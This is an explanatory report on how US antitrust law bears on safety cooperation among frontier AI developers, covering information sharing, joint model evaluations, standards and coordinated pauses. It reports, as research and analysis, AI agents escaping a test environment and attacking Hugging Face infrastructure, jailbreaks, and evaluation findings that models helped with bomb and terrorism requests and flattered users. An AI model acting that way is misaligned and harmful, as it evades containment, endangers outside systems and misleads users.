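# Antitrust law and coordination among AI developers: safe harbours, and separate rules for narrow and general AI

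## What does competition law forbid, and why would rival AI developers want to cooperate?

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, limits what rival firms may agree with one another. It matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because the few companies that train the most capable systems compete hard and have begun to talk about acting together on safety. Some people in those companies and some outside researchers think the law deters such cooperation. They ask for a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for kinds of conduct defined in advance. Other proposals use "safe harbour" to mean lighter rules for narrow-purpose AI systems, so that strict rules apply only to highly general ones.

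The first of these ideas became urgent on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay urging the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities until safety research could catch up, a policy he called pacing. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight for companies that might take part, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX joined the call the same day. It warns that such a commitment among competitors could look, in law, like an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked outside contributors whether an agreed slowdown is ordinary safety cooperation or conduct that needs special protection.

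### What the law protects

Congress passed the Sherman Act in 1890 and the Federal Trade Commission Act and the Clayton Act in 1914. These three statutes, with later amendments, are still the core of federal antitrust law. They describe unlawful conduct in general terms and leave the courts to decide which practices are illegal. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce them, says they aim to protect the process of competition for the benefit of consumers, so that businesses have strong reasons to work efficiently and keep prices down and quality up.

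Competition law forbids rival sellers from agreeing on what to charge or how much to make because such agreements leave customers without a better alternative. Normally, a customer who dislikes one seller's price or product can go to another, so each seller has to work to keep its customers.

### Section 1 and the need for an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act is the most important provision for AI developers. It outlaws any contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade" between US states or with other countries (FindLaw, *15 U.S.C. § 1*, 2024). A violation is a felony, with fines of up to $100 million for a corporation and up to $1 million and ten years in prison for an individual. The maximum fine can rise to twice what the conspirators gained or their victims lost, if either amount exceeds $100 million. The FTC notes that criminal cases typically concern intentional and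 clear violations such as price fixing, and that most enforcement is civil. A safety pact that developers announced publicly would therefore be more likely to lead to a civil suit than to a prosecution.

Section 1 applies only to "concerted" activity, according to *Sherman Act Section 1 Fundamentals*, a practice note by the law firm King & Spalding. It does not apply to a company that decides on its own to charge more, produce less or delay a product, because that company has made no agreement with anyone. Other provisions govern single firms, and they mainly restrict powerful companies from shutting out competitors, though merely having a monopoly is lawful.

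An agreement can be written or spoken, or a court can infer it from conduct. Identical prices do not prove an agreement. Wheat farmers charge similar prices because their wheat is similar, and petrol stations often change their prices together because the price of crude oil has changed. Matching terms become suspicious when no independent business reason explains them. The FTC adds that a public invitation to coordinate can also raise concerns, as when a company announces that it would end a price war if its rival did the same. A developer that publicly promises to hold back a model if others hold back theirs is in a rather similar position, and its promise might not count as acting alone.

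OpenAI's charter is a test case for the distinction between unilateral conduct and agreement. The company promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project with compatible values if that project comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human ability across most intellectual work, before OpenAI does. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, reads the promise to stop competing as arguably unilateral. The promise to assist is harder to read that way, because the other project would presumably have to accept the help, and the charter says details would be worked out in "case-by-case agreements". Once two companies put the clause into practice, a court might find an agreement to limit output. Felstead does not press the point far, because the triggering conditions are so vague that the clause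 may never operate.

### The per se rule and the rule of reason

Read literally, Section 1 would prohibit almost every commercial arrangement, since even two people who form a partnership stop competing with each other. In 1911 the Supreme Court therefore read the statute to cover only unreasonable restraints, according to FindLaw's *Executive Summary Of The Antitrust Laws*. Courts now have two main ways of deciding whether a restraint is unreasonable.

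Under the per se rule, some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices, divide markets or rig bids, are illegal regardless of their reasons or effects. Defendants may deny that they made an agreement, but if the plaintiff proves a plain price-fixing agreement, they may not argue that the prices were fair or that the agreement saved the trade from ruinous competition. The FTC gives the example of a group of optometrists who refused to treat patients from a vision-care network until the network raised its payment rates. According to Justia's *Antitrust Law Cases Outline*, the Supreme Court treated agreements on maximum prices the same as agreements on minimum prices in *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society*.

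The item on the list that troubles AI developers is the output restriction, an agreement between competitors to make, develop or release less than they otherwise would. The FTC calls it "just as illegal as direct price fixing", because a smaller supply drives up the price. Evidently, the FTC may challenge such an agreement even when its aim is not a higher price. In the FTC's example, competing oil importers agreed to stop bringing lubricants into Puerto Rico or selling them there, to press the legislature to repeal an environmental deposit fee, and they warned openly of shortages. The FTC challenged the agreement, alleging that it was inherently likely to harm competition and brought consumers no offsetting benefit.

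Most other agreements fall under the rule of reason, where a court weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. The standard example is the National Collegiate Athletic Association's (NCAA) television plan, which fixed prices and limited how many football games member colleges could sell to broadcasters. Such a plan would ordinarily be illegal per se. But competing teams cannot produce a season without agreeing on some things, such as the rules of the game, so the Supreme Court examined the plan's effects before striking it down.

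So a developer that escapes the per se rule gets a chance to justify its cooperation in court, but it can still lose. It is also unclear which benefits the court will count. The familiar ones are lower prices, better products, or a product that no firm could have made alone. A lower risk of disaster for people who never bought the product does not fit easily among these, though it is the main benefit that advocates of AI safety cooperation have in mind.

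### Who can sue

Two federal agencies enforce these rules. The Justice Department brings cases under the Sherman Act, and only it can obtain criminal sanctions. The FTC enforces its own statute, which bans "unfair methods of competition" and covers everything the Sherman Act forbids and somewhat more. State attorneys general may also bring federal suits, either for their states' residents or for the state itself as a purchaser. Most states have their own antitrust laws as well, which their attorneys general may enforce.

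Private plaintiffs can sue too. Any person whom an antitrust violation injures in "business or property" recovers "threefold the damages", plus the cost of the suit and a reasonable attorney's fee (Justia, *Suits by persons injured*, 2024). If two developers unlawfully agree to withhold a product, and a business customer proves that the delay cost it $10 million, the court awards the customer $30 million plus its legal costs. In a submission on private enforcement, the US authorities explained that tripling the damages is meant to give private parties enough incentive to take on expensive litigation.

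These possible plaintiffs matter to a cautious company lawyer because reassurance from the Justice Department does not stop a state attorney general or an aggrieved customer from suing. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) cites the Supreme Court's warning in *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* that businesses might avoid useful conduct near the legal borderline for fear of criminal punishment over an honest mistake. Felstead similarly argues that legal uncertainty can deter AI laboratories from safety work that would survive a challenge in court.

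### Why rivals might want an agreement on safety

Legal limits on cooperation matter to developers because competition may keep each of them from being as careful as it would like. The best-known explanation of this pressure is *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote when all three were at OpenAI. They argue that testing a system, curating its data and studying its likely effects take time and money, and delay is a disadvantage if the first company to market gains customers, scarce researchers and a lead that others find hard to close. If one company reduces its safety work to move faster, its expected place in the race improves and everyone else's gets worse, which gives the others a reason to reduce theirs. They may all end up in about the same order as before, with more dangerous products.

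Economists call this a collective action problem. Everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each does better for itself by not cooperating, given what it expects the others to do. Suppose developers A and B have each finished a model and must choose whether to test it for 60 more days or release it now. The numbers below are invented and represent how good each outcome is for each developer.

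| Illustrative payoffs | B tests for 60 more days | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests for 60 more days** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A releases now** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B tests, A gets 3 by testing and 4 by releasing. If B releases, A gets 0 by testing and 1 by releasing. Releasing is better for A in both cases, and because the table is symmetrical, it is better for B too. Both therefore release and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had tested.

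More trust between A and B would not solve this problem, because A does better by releasing whatever it expects B to do. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will test. Testing is then worth 3*p* to A, and releasing is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1. Releasing is therefore worth one point more for any value of *p*, even if A is certain that B will test.

A binding agreement changes the payoffs. Suppose A and B sign a contract under which a developer that releases early pays a penalty worth 2 points. Releasing early now yields 2 instead of 4 if the rival tests, and −1 instead of 1 if the rival also releases early. Testing is the better choice in both cases, so both developers test and get 3. Any penalty above 1 point would have the same effect. For the contract to work, each developer must be able to check on the other, and Askell and colleagues concede that in practice it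 may be unclear whether a company is keeping its word. The contract must also be lawful, since a court is unlikely to enforce a promise that Section 1 forbids.

The numbers in the table would also describe a price war if "test for 60 more days" became "keep the price high" and "release now" became "cut the price". Both sellers cut, both earn 1, and both would want a binding agreement that restored them to 3. That agreement is price fixing. As Askell and colleagues observe, a price war is also a collective action problem, but its result is mostly good for consumers, and antitrust law exists to keep such contests going. The developers' race on safety is different because it can leave systems less safe than either the public or the companies would want, and part of the harm falls on outsiders, as it does with pollution. The two agreements differ only in their effects on people who are not in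 the table, so a judge who knew only what the developers stood to gain could not tell the agreements apart.

Askell and colleagues stress that companies can agree on a level of safety work and still compete in everything else. That seems right for much cooperation, such as sharing test methods. It fits the 60-day example less well, because a promise to keep testing is also a promise about the release date, and customers wait two months for a product they might have had at once. Askell and colleagues also recommended joint research, but added that it must be procompetitive and comply with antitrust law.

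### How far the model fits

The argument is theoretical, as its authors acknowledge. It assumes at least a moderate advantage to being first, but they cite research suggesting that latecomers often do better because they can learn from the leader's spending and mistakes. It also treats the choice as a single event, whereas companies that deal with each other repeatedly can reward restraint and punish its absence, which usually makes cooperation easier.

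Two former OpenAI safety researchers have described this pressure. When Jan Leike resigned as the company's head of alignment in May 2024, he said that safety culture had "taken a back seat to shiny products". Felstead quotes him and another safety researcher, who left a few months later and thought that even a responsible laboratory could not stop others from cutting corners to catch up. Their accounts show that people close to the work feel they are in a race, but both come from one company and do not measure how much the race has reduced testing.

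However, events in 2026 also suggest that a developer will sometimes slow down alone. In July about 1,200 AI agents, most of them running an unreleased OpenAI model, escaped from a test environment, and hundreds of them attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Holland & Knight reports that OpenAI then paused part of its training and slowed its wider development work. Under the payoffs in the 60-day table, no developer would do that alone. The most likely explanation is that the public accident changed those payoffs, because carrying on as before would now have harmed OpenAI itself. Slowing down after an accident is a weaker safeguard than testing before one, but it doesn't require rivals to agree and raises no question under Section 1.

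### The view that competition rewards safety

Some former antitrust officials doubt that AI developers need to coordinate. Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said in 2026 that AI firms "do not need to coordinate in order to deliver safe and secure products", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. He added that legitimate collaboration on safety needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, argued that existing law already deals with dangerous and defective products.

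This position has a respectable economic basis, which Askell and colleagues set out fairly. Buyers who can tell safe products from unsafe ones will pay more for the safe ones. A company that sells something dangerous loses its reputation, invites regulation and may have to pay damages. In the table, these forces lower the reward for releasing alone. If that reward falls from 4 to 2 and the other numbers stay the same, testing becomes A's better choice whenever A thinks B is more likely than not to test. Trust can then encourage testing without a signed agreement. The same mechanism may explain why drug companies, which also gain from speed, do not keep lowering safety standards to compete, since regulation and liability have raised the minimum to a level that most people accept.

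How well competition makes AI safe depends on what buyers can see and on who gets hurt. A business will notice if a model gives unreliable answers or leaks its data, and can switch to another supplier. It is much less able to judge whether the model might help somebody build a weapon, and it would bear only a small part of the harm if the model did. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians as well as the cars' buyers. Liability is also limited, because no company can pay out more than it has. Competition is therefore likely to do a fair job of ensuring everyday reliability but a poor job of preventing rare disasters that harm outsiders, so the case for cooperation is strongest when the aim is to prevent those disasters.

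Even in that case, an agreement between rivals is only one possible remedy. A law requiring every developer to test for 60 more days would produce the same outcome for A and B as their contract, without any agreement between them. The Brookings commentary favours a middle course, in which government supervises the writing of common safety standards and the market rewards companies that exceed them.

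### Two meanings of "safe harbour"

A coordination safe harbour is a rule stating in advance that specified kinds of cooperation between competitors will not count as antitrust violations, or will carry reduced liability. Felstead proposes rules of this kind. If a safe harbour covered A and B's 60-day contract, they could sign it without fear of triple damages.

A narrow-AI safe harbour exempts AI systems of limited generality from duties or liability that apply to general ones. It does not concern agreements between companies, so even a company with no competitors could benefit from it. The reasoning behind it appears in Keep The Future Human, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who would place strict legal responsibility on developers of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and capability. He would class building or running such a system as an "abnormally dangerous" activity.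 He considers capable systems that are narrow and very controllable, such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo, among the least problematic.

Safe harbours and separate rules for narrow and general AI both require someone to decide which systems are dangerous enough for special treatment. That decision determines when rivals may act together under a safe harbour and which developers must follow the stricter rules.

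## Which kinds of safety cooperation carry legal risk in the United States?

Most forms of safety cooperation between developers are milder than a contract to delay a release, like the 60-day one between A and B. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) lists seven forms: testing one another's models, reporting incidents, exchanging safety methods, pooling computing power, jointly building models for use in evaluations, setting technical standards, and pausing development when a model crosses a danger threshold. Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield count fourteen in their work on European law. Felstead sees "considerable risk" in an agreement to pause, but thinks courts would probably uphold most of the other six under the rule of reason. Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, likewise argues that developers have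 more room for joint safety work than the recent debate suggests.

The legal risk comes mainly from three possible harms. Rivals that learn one another's plans may compete less hard, even if they never agree to. A group of companies may shut others out by denying them something they need to compete. And rivals may restrict output. In general, the risk rises as cooperation comes closer to deciding what customers can buy and when.

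Felstead also discusses price fixing and the division of markets, which developers can easily avoid because no safety project needs them. Two companies might agree not to sell their safest models below a certain price, so that both can afford safety research. Or one might agree to serve only businesses and the other only consumers, to avoid duplicating work. Courts would probably hold both agreements illegal per se.

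### Publishing research

A developer that publishes a safety method gives it to everyone at once, including its smallest competitors. It can do this without anyone's consent, so there is usually no agreement for Section 1 to forbid. Developers also publish together through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that several leading developers fund. Its *Publications* page lists more than 20 briefs and technical reports since October 2023, on subjects such as how to test models for dangerous abilities.

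A paper carries more legal risk if it also announces plans, because a conditional promise to hold back a model can look like an invitation to coordinate wherever it appears. Developers can reduce this risk by publishing results without discussing future products.

Some findings should not be published, though. A working method for getting a model to explain how to make a nerve agent would help attackers at least as much as it would help other developers.

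### Sharing threats and vulnerabilities

Developers share some technical findings privately, such as a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards) or signs that a particular group is trying to break into their systems. The legal worry is that the conversation will drift to business plans. A company can warn a rival that a prompt that defeats its own filter may defeat the rival's too, without revealing anything about prices or products. But if it adds that it is holding its new model until March to fix the filter, it has disclosed a launch date.

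Cybersecurity provides a precedent. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A year later Congress exempted exchanges of threat indicators and defensive measures from the antitrust laws. In his 2026 article, Felstead sees some merit in the argument that this exemption already covers relevant AI research, but he would prefer Congress to make this explicit. Mondaq accepts the comparison for specific vulnerabilities, malicious uses, incident reports and defensive techniques, but sees greater legal risk in talks about model capabilities, release timing and training investment.

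The Frontier Model Forum runs the best-documented channel of this kind. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. According to the Forum's *Membership* page, a member must show that it can build frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must also publish its guidelines for evaluating risks, have safety reviews that can delay or suspend a launch, and help pay for the Forum's work for at least three years.

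Members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement in March 2025 to share three categories of information, according to its *FMF Information Sharing* page. The first is flaws in models, such as jailbreaks. The second is threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access. The third is "capabilities of concern", which are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks.

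Information about flaws and threats is much like the material that the 2014 statement covered, but information about capabilities of concern is riskier to share. If a developer tells its rivals that a model still in training has become very good at finding software flaws, they learn something about its next product and perhaps that a launch is near. The developer could lower the risk by describing the capability and the test that revealed it without naming the model or giving any dates, and by sending the report only to safety staff.

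Members of the Frontier Model Forum had exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols by February 2026, according to its *Progress Update*. The Forum says that its legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property and ensure "antitrust compliance". Outsiders cannot easily check this because, as Felstead noted in 2025, very few details of the arrangements are public. The main visible precaution is that the agreement does not cover prices, customers or release dates. In a May brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) still asked for clearer frameworks and protections for companies that share information.

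The Forum's membership in 2025 did not include Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI) or any Chinese developer. If a member discovers a jailbreak that works on almost every model and shares it only within the Forum, outsiders' models stay vulnerable after members have fixed theirs. This puts the outsiders at a disadvantage and leaves the public less safe. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. Doing so would probably help more than any other precaution if the Forum were accused of excluding competitors.

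Companies sometimes have commercial as well as safety reasons for sharing information. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies use the Forum to help detect adversarial distillation, in which a competitor extracts a model's outputs, in breach of the terms of service, to improve its own model. The companies have a commercial interest in stopping Chinese competitors from doing this, regardless of any safety concerns. Sharing the technical signs of distillation is still much like sharing the signs of a break-in. But if the companies agreed on which customers to cut off, they would come close to a boycott, so each should decide alone.

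### Testing each other's models

A company learns more about a competitor's model by testing it than by receiving a bug report. In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety tests on the other's models, and both published results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) and ran the same tests on its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 for comparison.

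All these models were already on the market, and the testers used the public interface open to any software developer. Each company relaxed some of the interface's safety filters because they would have interfered with the tests. The companies also exchanged results before publication to avoid major misunderstandings.

For the most labour-intensive part of its work, Anthropic had one AI model play users and invent difficult situations for the model under test, in thousands of simulated conversations. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often cooperated with clearly harmful requests, such as requests for bomb recipes and help planning terrorist attacks, although safeguards outside the models might have prevented this in practice. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat Anthropic's best public models on most of the tests. All the models except o3 showed some sycophancy, meaning they flattered users and agreed with them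 too readily.

OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. On questions designed to provoke factual errors, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while the two OpenAI models refused less and gave more false answers. Neither company treated the results as an exact ranking, since each knew its own models better and had more access to them. But Bowman and colleagues say that OpenAI's tests helped them learn about the limitations of Anthropic's models.

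The exercise carried little antitrust risk because neither company had to reveal its plans. Any customer could have bought access to the same models and run similar tests, though without the relaxed filters. Both companies published their findings, so other developers could learn from them. Neither company's account includes a promise to delay or withdraw a product if the other found a fault.

Testing a model before its release would raise a harder antitrust question. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August 2025, weeks after the tests. If Anthropic had tested GPT-5 in June, it would have learned what a main competitor's next product could do and might have guessed when it would appear, in time to adjust its own launch. Yet testing before release does more for safety, because the developer can still fix what the testers find before launch. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may have limited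 the exercise to released models, but ordinary commercial secrecy would explain the choice equally well.

An independent tester could largely remove the difficulty. OpenAI mentions two government bodies that could help standardise such tests, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. If such a body tested both companies' unreleased models and reported each result only to the model's developer, neither company would see the other's product early. The companies would lose some of the benefit of comparing findings directly, but they could compare them after launch, as they did in 2025.

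### Common testing standards

Rivals that write a standard together exchange test designs, scoring rules and evidence about which tests predict real harm. A shared measure of how often a model gives dangerous help leaves each company free to launch at any score. It also lets buyers compare products, which should strengthen competition on safety. The legal risk is greater when a standard requires companies to build their products in a particular way, because they then stop competing to find a better method.

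US courts have been fairly tolerant of technical cooperation. In a case cited by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, plaintiffs accused competing car manufacturers of exchanging sensitive technical data and agreeing to use "only certain technical solutions". A federal court in California declined to apply the per se rule, reasoning that standard-setting is lawful in most instances. Felstead adds that the federal National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge the work of standards development organisations under the rule of reason.

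Three of the largest developers may soon rely on this tolerance. In September 2026, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were planning their own safety standards body, without government oversight, and hoped to launch it by early 2027. One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce discussion thought such a body could deal with safety concerns within existing law. Another warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications".

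Both contributors could be right, because the risk depends heavily on who writes the standard and how. Mondaq advises companies to adopt safeguards on participation and governance and to consider in advance whom an arrangement might exclude. For a testing standard, sensible safeguards would be publishing drafts, giving small developers and outside experts a real vote, and letting companies use any method that produces the required result.

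### Pooling staff, data and computing power

Companies that pool resources work together over months or years, so they have many more chances to learn things about each other that they should not know. Engineers who share an office talk about their other projects, and a schedule for shared computers may reveal when a partner expects to be training its next model. Felstead supports pooling because it would speed up safety testing and help smaller laboratories that cannot afford enough computing power.

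Pooling can also reduce the number of independent attempts to solve a problem. The agencies' 2000 guidelines, which they withdrew in December 2024, presumed a research collaboration lawful if at least three other independently controlled research efforts could serve as close substitutes for it. A joint safety project that included all the frontier developers would have failed that test. If such a project chose the wrong method, there might be no one left trying others.

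The National Cooperative Research and Production Act also offers some protection. It requires courts to apply the rule of reason to joint ventures for research, experimental production and testing, and the exchange of research information. However, the relevant provision refers to people making or performing "a contract", so an informal arrangement might fall outside it. The statute also does not protect exchanges of information about costs, prices or marketing that the venture does not reasonably need.

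The Mercatus Center wants the agencies to go further and presume that genuine AI research ventures are good for competition if the partners keep them reasonably limited to work such as research, testing and validation. That limit is a sensible precaution even without the presumption. Partners could give the venture its own staff and computers and keep product managers out of it. They could also divide up research questions, with one company studying jailbreaks and another deception, as long as they did not also divide up products or customers.

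### Common conditions for release

Agreements on release conditions carry the greatest risk of any cooperation short of a pause, because they directly affect what companies sell. Suppose A and B agree that neither will launch a model until an outside laboratory has confirmed that the model cannot give serious help to someone making a biological weapon. They need to exchange very little information. But if A's model fails the test, A's customers must wait or do without it, and can argue that A and B have agreed to reduce output.

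In September 2026, four subscribers to AI services made a similar argument in a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They claimed that an agreement to slow development would reduce the value of their subscriptions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

A and B would have a better defence than companies that simply agreed to release fewer models. Each could launch as soon as its own model passed, whatever happened to the other's, and they could argue that customers benefit from a reliable assurance of safety. Their defence would still be uncertain. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act does not cover agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of a participant's products, so it would not guarantee that a court would judge their agreement under the rule of reason. A court might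 also refuse to accept the assurance as a justification if it mainly benefits people other than customers.

The safest way to set such conditions is for each company to adopt its own. The Forum's entry requirements come close to this. A member must have safety reviews that can delay a launch, but it decides what the reviews require and when to act on them. Companies that want more uniform conditions could publish a recommended threshold that each developer is free to depart from.

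This freedom removes much of the benefit of an agreement. The 60-day contract worked only because it carried a penalty, whereas a company that ignores a recommendation risks little more than public embarrassment. So developers who follow the safest legal advice will often end up with conditions that fail when competition is strongest.

### Shared thresholds and exclusive access

Safety cooperation can hurt competitors as well as customers. *The "Safety" Cartel*, a July 2026 article in the newsletter AI Central, argues that helping to set a safety threshold gives a company influence over whether and when a competitor's model can pass it.

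This could happen without bad faith. Suppose the leading developers agree on a testing programme that costs $5 million per model. A company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.025% of it to test one model, while a start-up with revenue of $50 million would spend 10%. The start-up could ignore the programme if it were truly voluntary. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all belonged to the Forum in 2025, rent out much of the computing power that smaller developers depend on. If they agreed to host only models that had completed the programme, the start-up would have to pay for testing or look for another supplier.

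Thresholds can still be a good idea despite this objection. A model that can help someone make a weapon is dangerous whoever built it, and a threshold that kept it off the market would be working as intended. The objection is strongest when the cost of compliance depends more on a company's size than on the danger of its model, or when the companies that wrote the threshold also decide who has met it. Cheaper tests for less capable models and an independent judge would help.

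Project Glasswing raises the problem of exclusion more sharply. Anthropic says its Claude Mythos model found thousands of security flaws in a single day, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In 2026 the company withheld the model from the public and gave a version called Mythos Preview to a consortium of more than 40 companies, which could use it only to find and fix flaws in important systems. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and the security company CrowdStrike. Anthropic said the project should give defenders "a durable advantage" over attackers, as quoted by Enterprise Security Tech.

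In April, Madhavi Singh argued in *ProMarket*, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that the consortium might violate Section 1. Her main concern is the head start it gives members. Google can use Mythos Preview to secure its browser while competing browser makers wait, and their products may be easier to attack once similar models become widely available. CrowdStrike gains the same lead over smaller security firms. Singh thinks a court might treat this as a concerted refusal to deal, a kind of boycott that can be illegal per se. She also worries that the members' private exchange of technical data and "best practices" could align their market behaviour, and that these practices could become unofficial standards that keep others out.

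Singh also doubts that the secrecy was necessary. She recalls that OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2 as too dangerous, and that the large-scale harms it feared did not follow the model's release. She notes that OpenAI, Meta and Oracle were missing from the consortium and that the criteria for choosing members were unclear.

The head start is a real competitive harm, but the boycott argument is weaker. A company may normally choose its own customers, and in Singh's account, Anthropic formed the consortium itself. She calls the exclusion a collective decision but gives no evidence that the partners took part in it. Her case would be much stronger if Google had helped decide which browser makers could join. Anthropic also had a plausible reason to limit access, since attackers could also use a model that finds software flaws. When a partner repairs widely used software, the other companies that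 use it also benefit.

Singh wants the consortium's members to seek a business review letter rather than disband. In such a letter, the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a planned arrangement. During its review, the department could examine how long exclusive access should last, limit information sharing to security risks, and check that partners do not use the model to improve their commercial products. She points out that the department issued these letters quickly to medical suppliers during the COVID-19 pandemic.

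The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, worries more about discouraging useful cooperation. In comments to the agencies in May, it asked for clear safe harbours for joint work on AI safety and cybersecurity, so that industry can act early against threats. Both concerns are reasonable in a case like Glasswing. Publishing the admission criteria and setting a fixed end date for exclusive access would address much of Singh's complaint without requiring Anthropic to give the model to everyone.

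## Could rival developers lawfully agree to pause or slow down?

Most safety cooperation affects customers only indirectly, but a pause deliberately keeps a product from them. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) writes that a coordinated pause may be the most valuable safety measure open to the industry, despite the legal risk. Under US law, a bare agreement between rivals to stop work would probably be illegal. Developers would have a better defence if the pause were short and supported joint safety work that could not happen without it. They may also lawfully pause at the same time if each decides independently.

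### How a coordinated pause would work

The most developed proposal is *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. They tie each pause to a test result instead of a fixed date. A developer stops when a test shows that its model has a dangerous capability, such as the ability to help somebody make a biological weapon. The scheme has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
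2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. The other developers receive notice of the failure and pause work on similar models.
4. Developers investigate the capability and put safeguards in place.
5. Work resumes once the models meet defined safety thresholds.

Suppose developer A finds that its unfinished model can break into well-defended computer networks. A stops training the model and tells B. B has built a model of about the same size in much the same way, so B's model may well develop the same ability. B stops too, even though its model has not failed a test. Each company resumes training when its model meets the threshold, for example by refusing to carry out such attacks however hard the testers push it.

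If only A had to stop after failing a test, B could overtake it, so A would have a reason to avoid tests it might fail. The third step makes B stop as well, so A loses much less by reporting a failure. But this step also creates most of the antitrust risk, because B's customers must wait for B's product when A's fails a test.

An earlier appeal for a pause had no such mechanism. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter asking all developers to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. According to Felstead, this was because no company could be confident the others would follow. That is plausible, though some developers may have thought a pause was unnecessary.

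### Why a credible pause proves an agreement

In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, published an essay on recursive self-improvement, the ability of an AI system to design and develop its own successor without human help. Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause temporarily if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It saw little use in stopping alone, since that would only change who was in front and might let the least cautious developers catch up.

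Anthropic says a credible pause requires several well-resourced developers, in more than one country, to agree to stop under the same conditions. Each must be able to verify that the others have stopped, and together they must settle what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

These are sensible conditions, but Felstead points out that the features that make a pause work would also prove that competitors had made an agreement, and on what terms. Plaintiffs in Section 1 cases often struggle to prove that rivals agreed to anything, but here the companies would supply the proof themselves. Their written commitment would be the agreement, and A's notice to B would explain why B stopped work on a model that had passed its own tests. Inspection reports would show that each company's restraint depended on the other's, and a schedule of penalties would show that neither could freely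 change its mind. Price-fixing cartels need similar arrangements because each seller wants to know whether the others are cheating on the agreed price.

Developers could lower the legal risk by leaving these features out, but the pause would then probably fail. In the 60-day example, a developer that released early while its rival tested would still get 3.5 points after a half-point penalty, more than the 3 points for testing. A pause in training also needs inspections, because a company might train a model for months without its competitors finding out. A delay in release does not need them, because everyone would notice a product launch.

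Anthropic's statement carries much less risk than the pact it describes. The company said publicly what it expected to do under certain conditions, and it promised nothing to a particular rival. But if other developers later paused on the same terms, a plaintiff would probably quote the essay as an offer that they had accepted.

### Four versions of the scheme

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of their scheme, and the antitrust risk depends largely on how far each one binds the developers.

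Under voluntary pausing, each developer decides for itself whether to stop, encouraged mainly by public pressure. Felstead sees little legal risk in this because it involves no agreement. OpenAI's partial pause after the July attack on Hugging Face was an example. To limit its legal risk, a company that finds a dangerous capability could publish the finding without asking its rivals to respond or discussing their plans with them. The rivals would then know about the danger but would have no obligation to stop.

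A formal pausing agreement solves that problem but carries the greatest legal risk. Because the developers commit to supplying less, a court might treat the agreement as a "naked" restriction, one whose only purpose is to limit competition, which would make it illegal per se. Careful drafting might not make it lawful, because a court that applies the per se rule does not consider whether the test was well designed or whether the pause was longer than necessary.

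With a shared auditor, A and B each sign a separate contract with the same outside body, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses, but they sign no contract with each other. Felstead considers this more defensible than a direct agreement, but he notes that one company's failure still suppresses another's output. Courts have also found conspiracies among companies that dealt only with a common partner. In *Toys "R" Us v. FTC* (2000), a federal appeals court upheld a finding that the retailer had organised a boycott through separate understandings with toy manufacturers. Each manufacturer was willing to limit what it sold to discount warehouse clubs as long as its competitors did the same. A developer that signed with the auditor only because its rivals were signing would be in a similar position.

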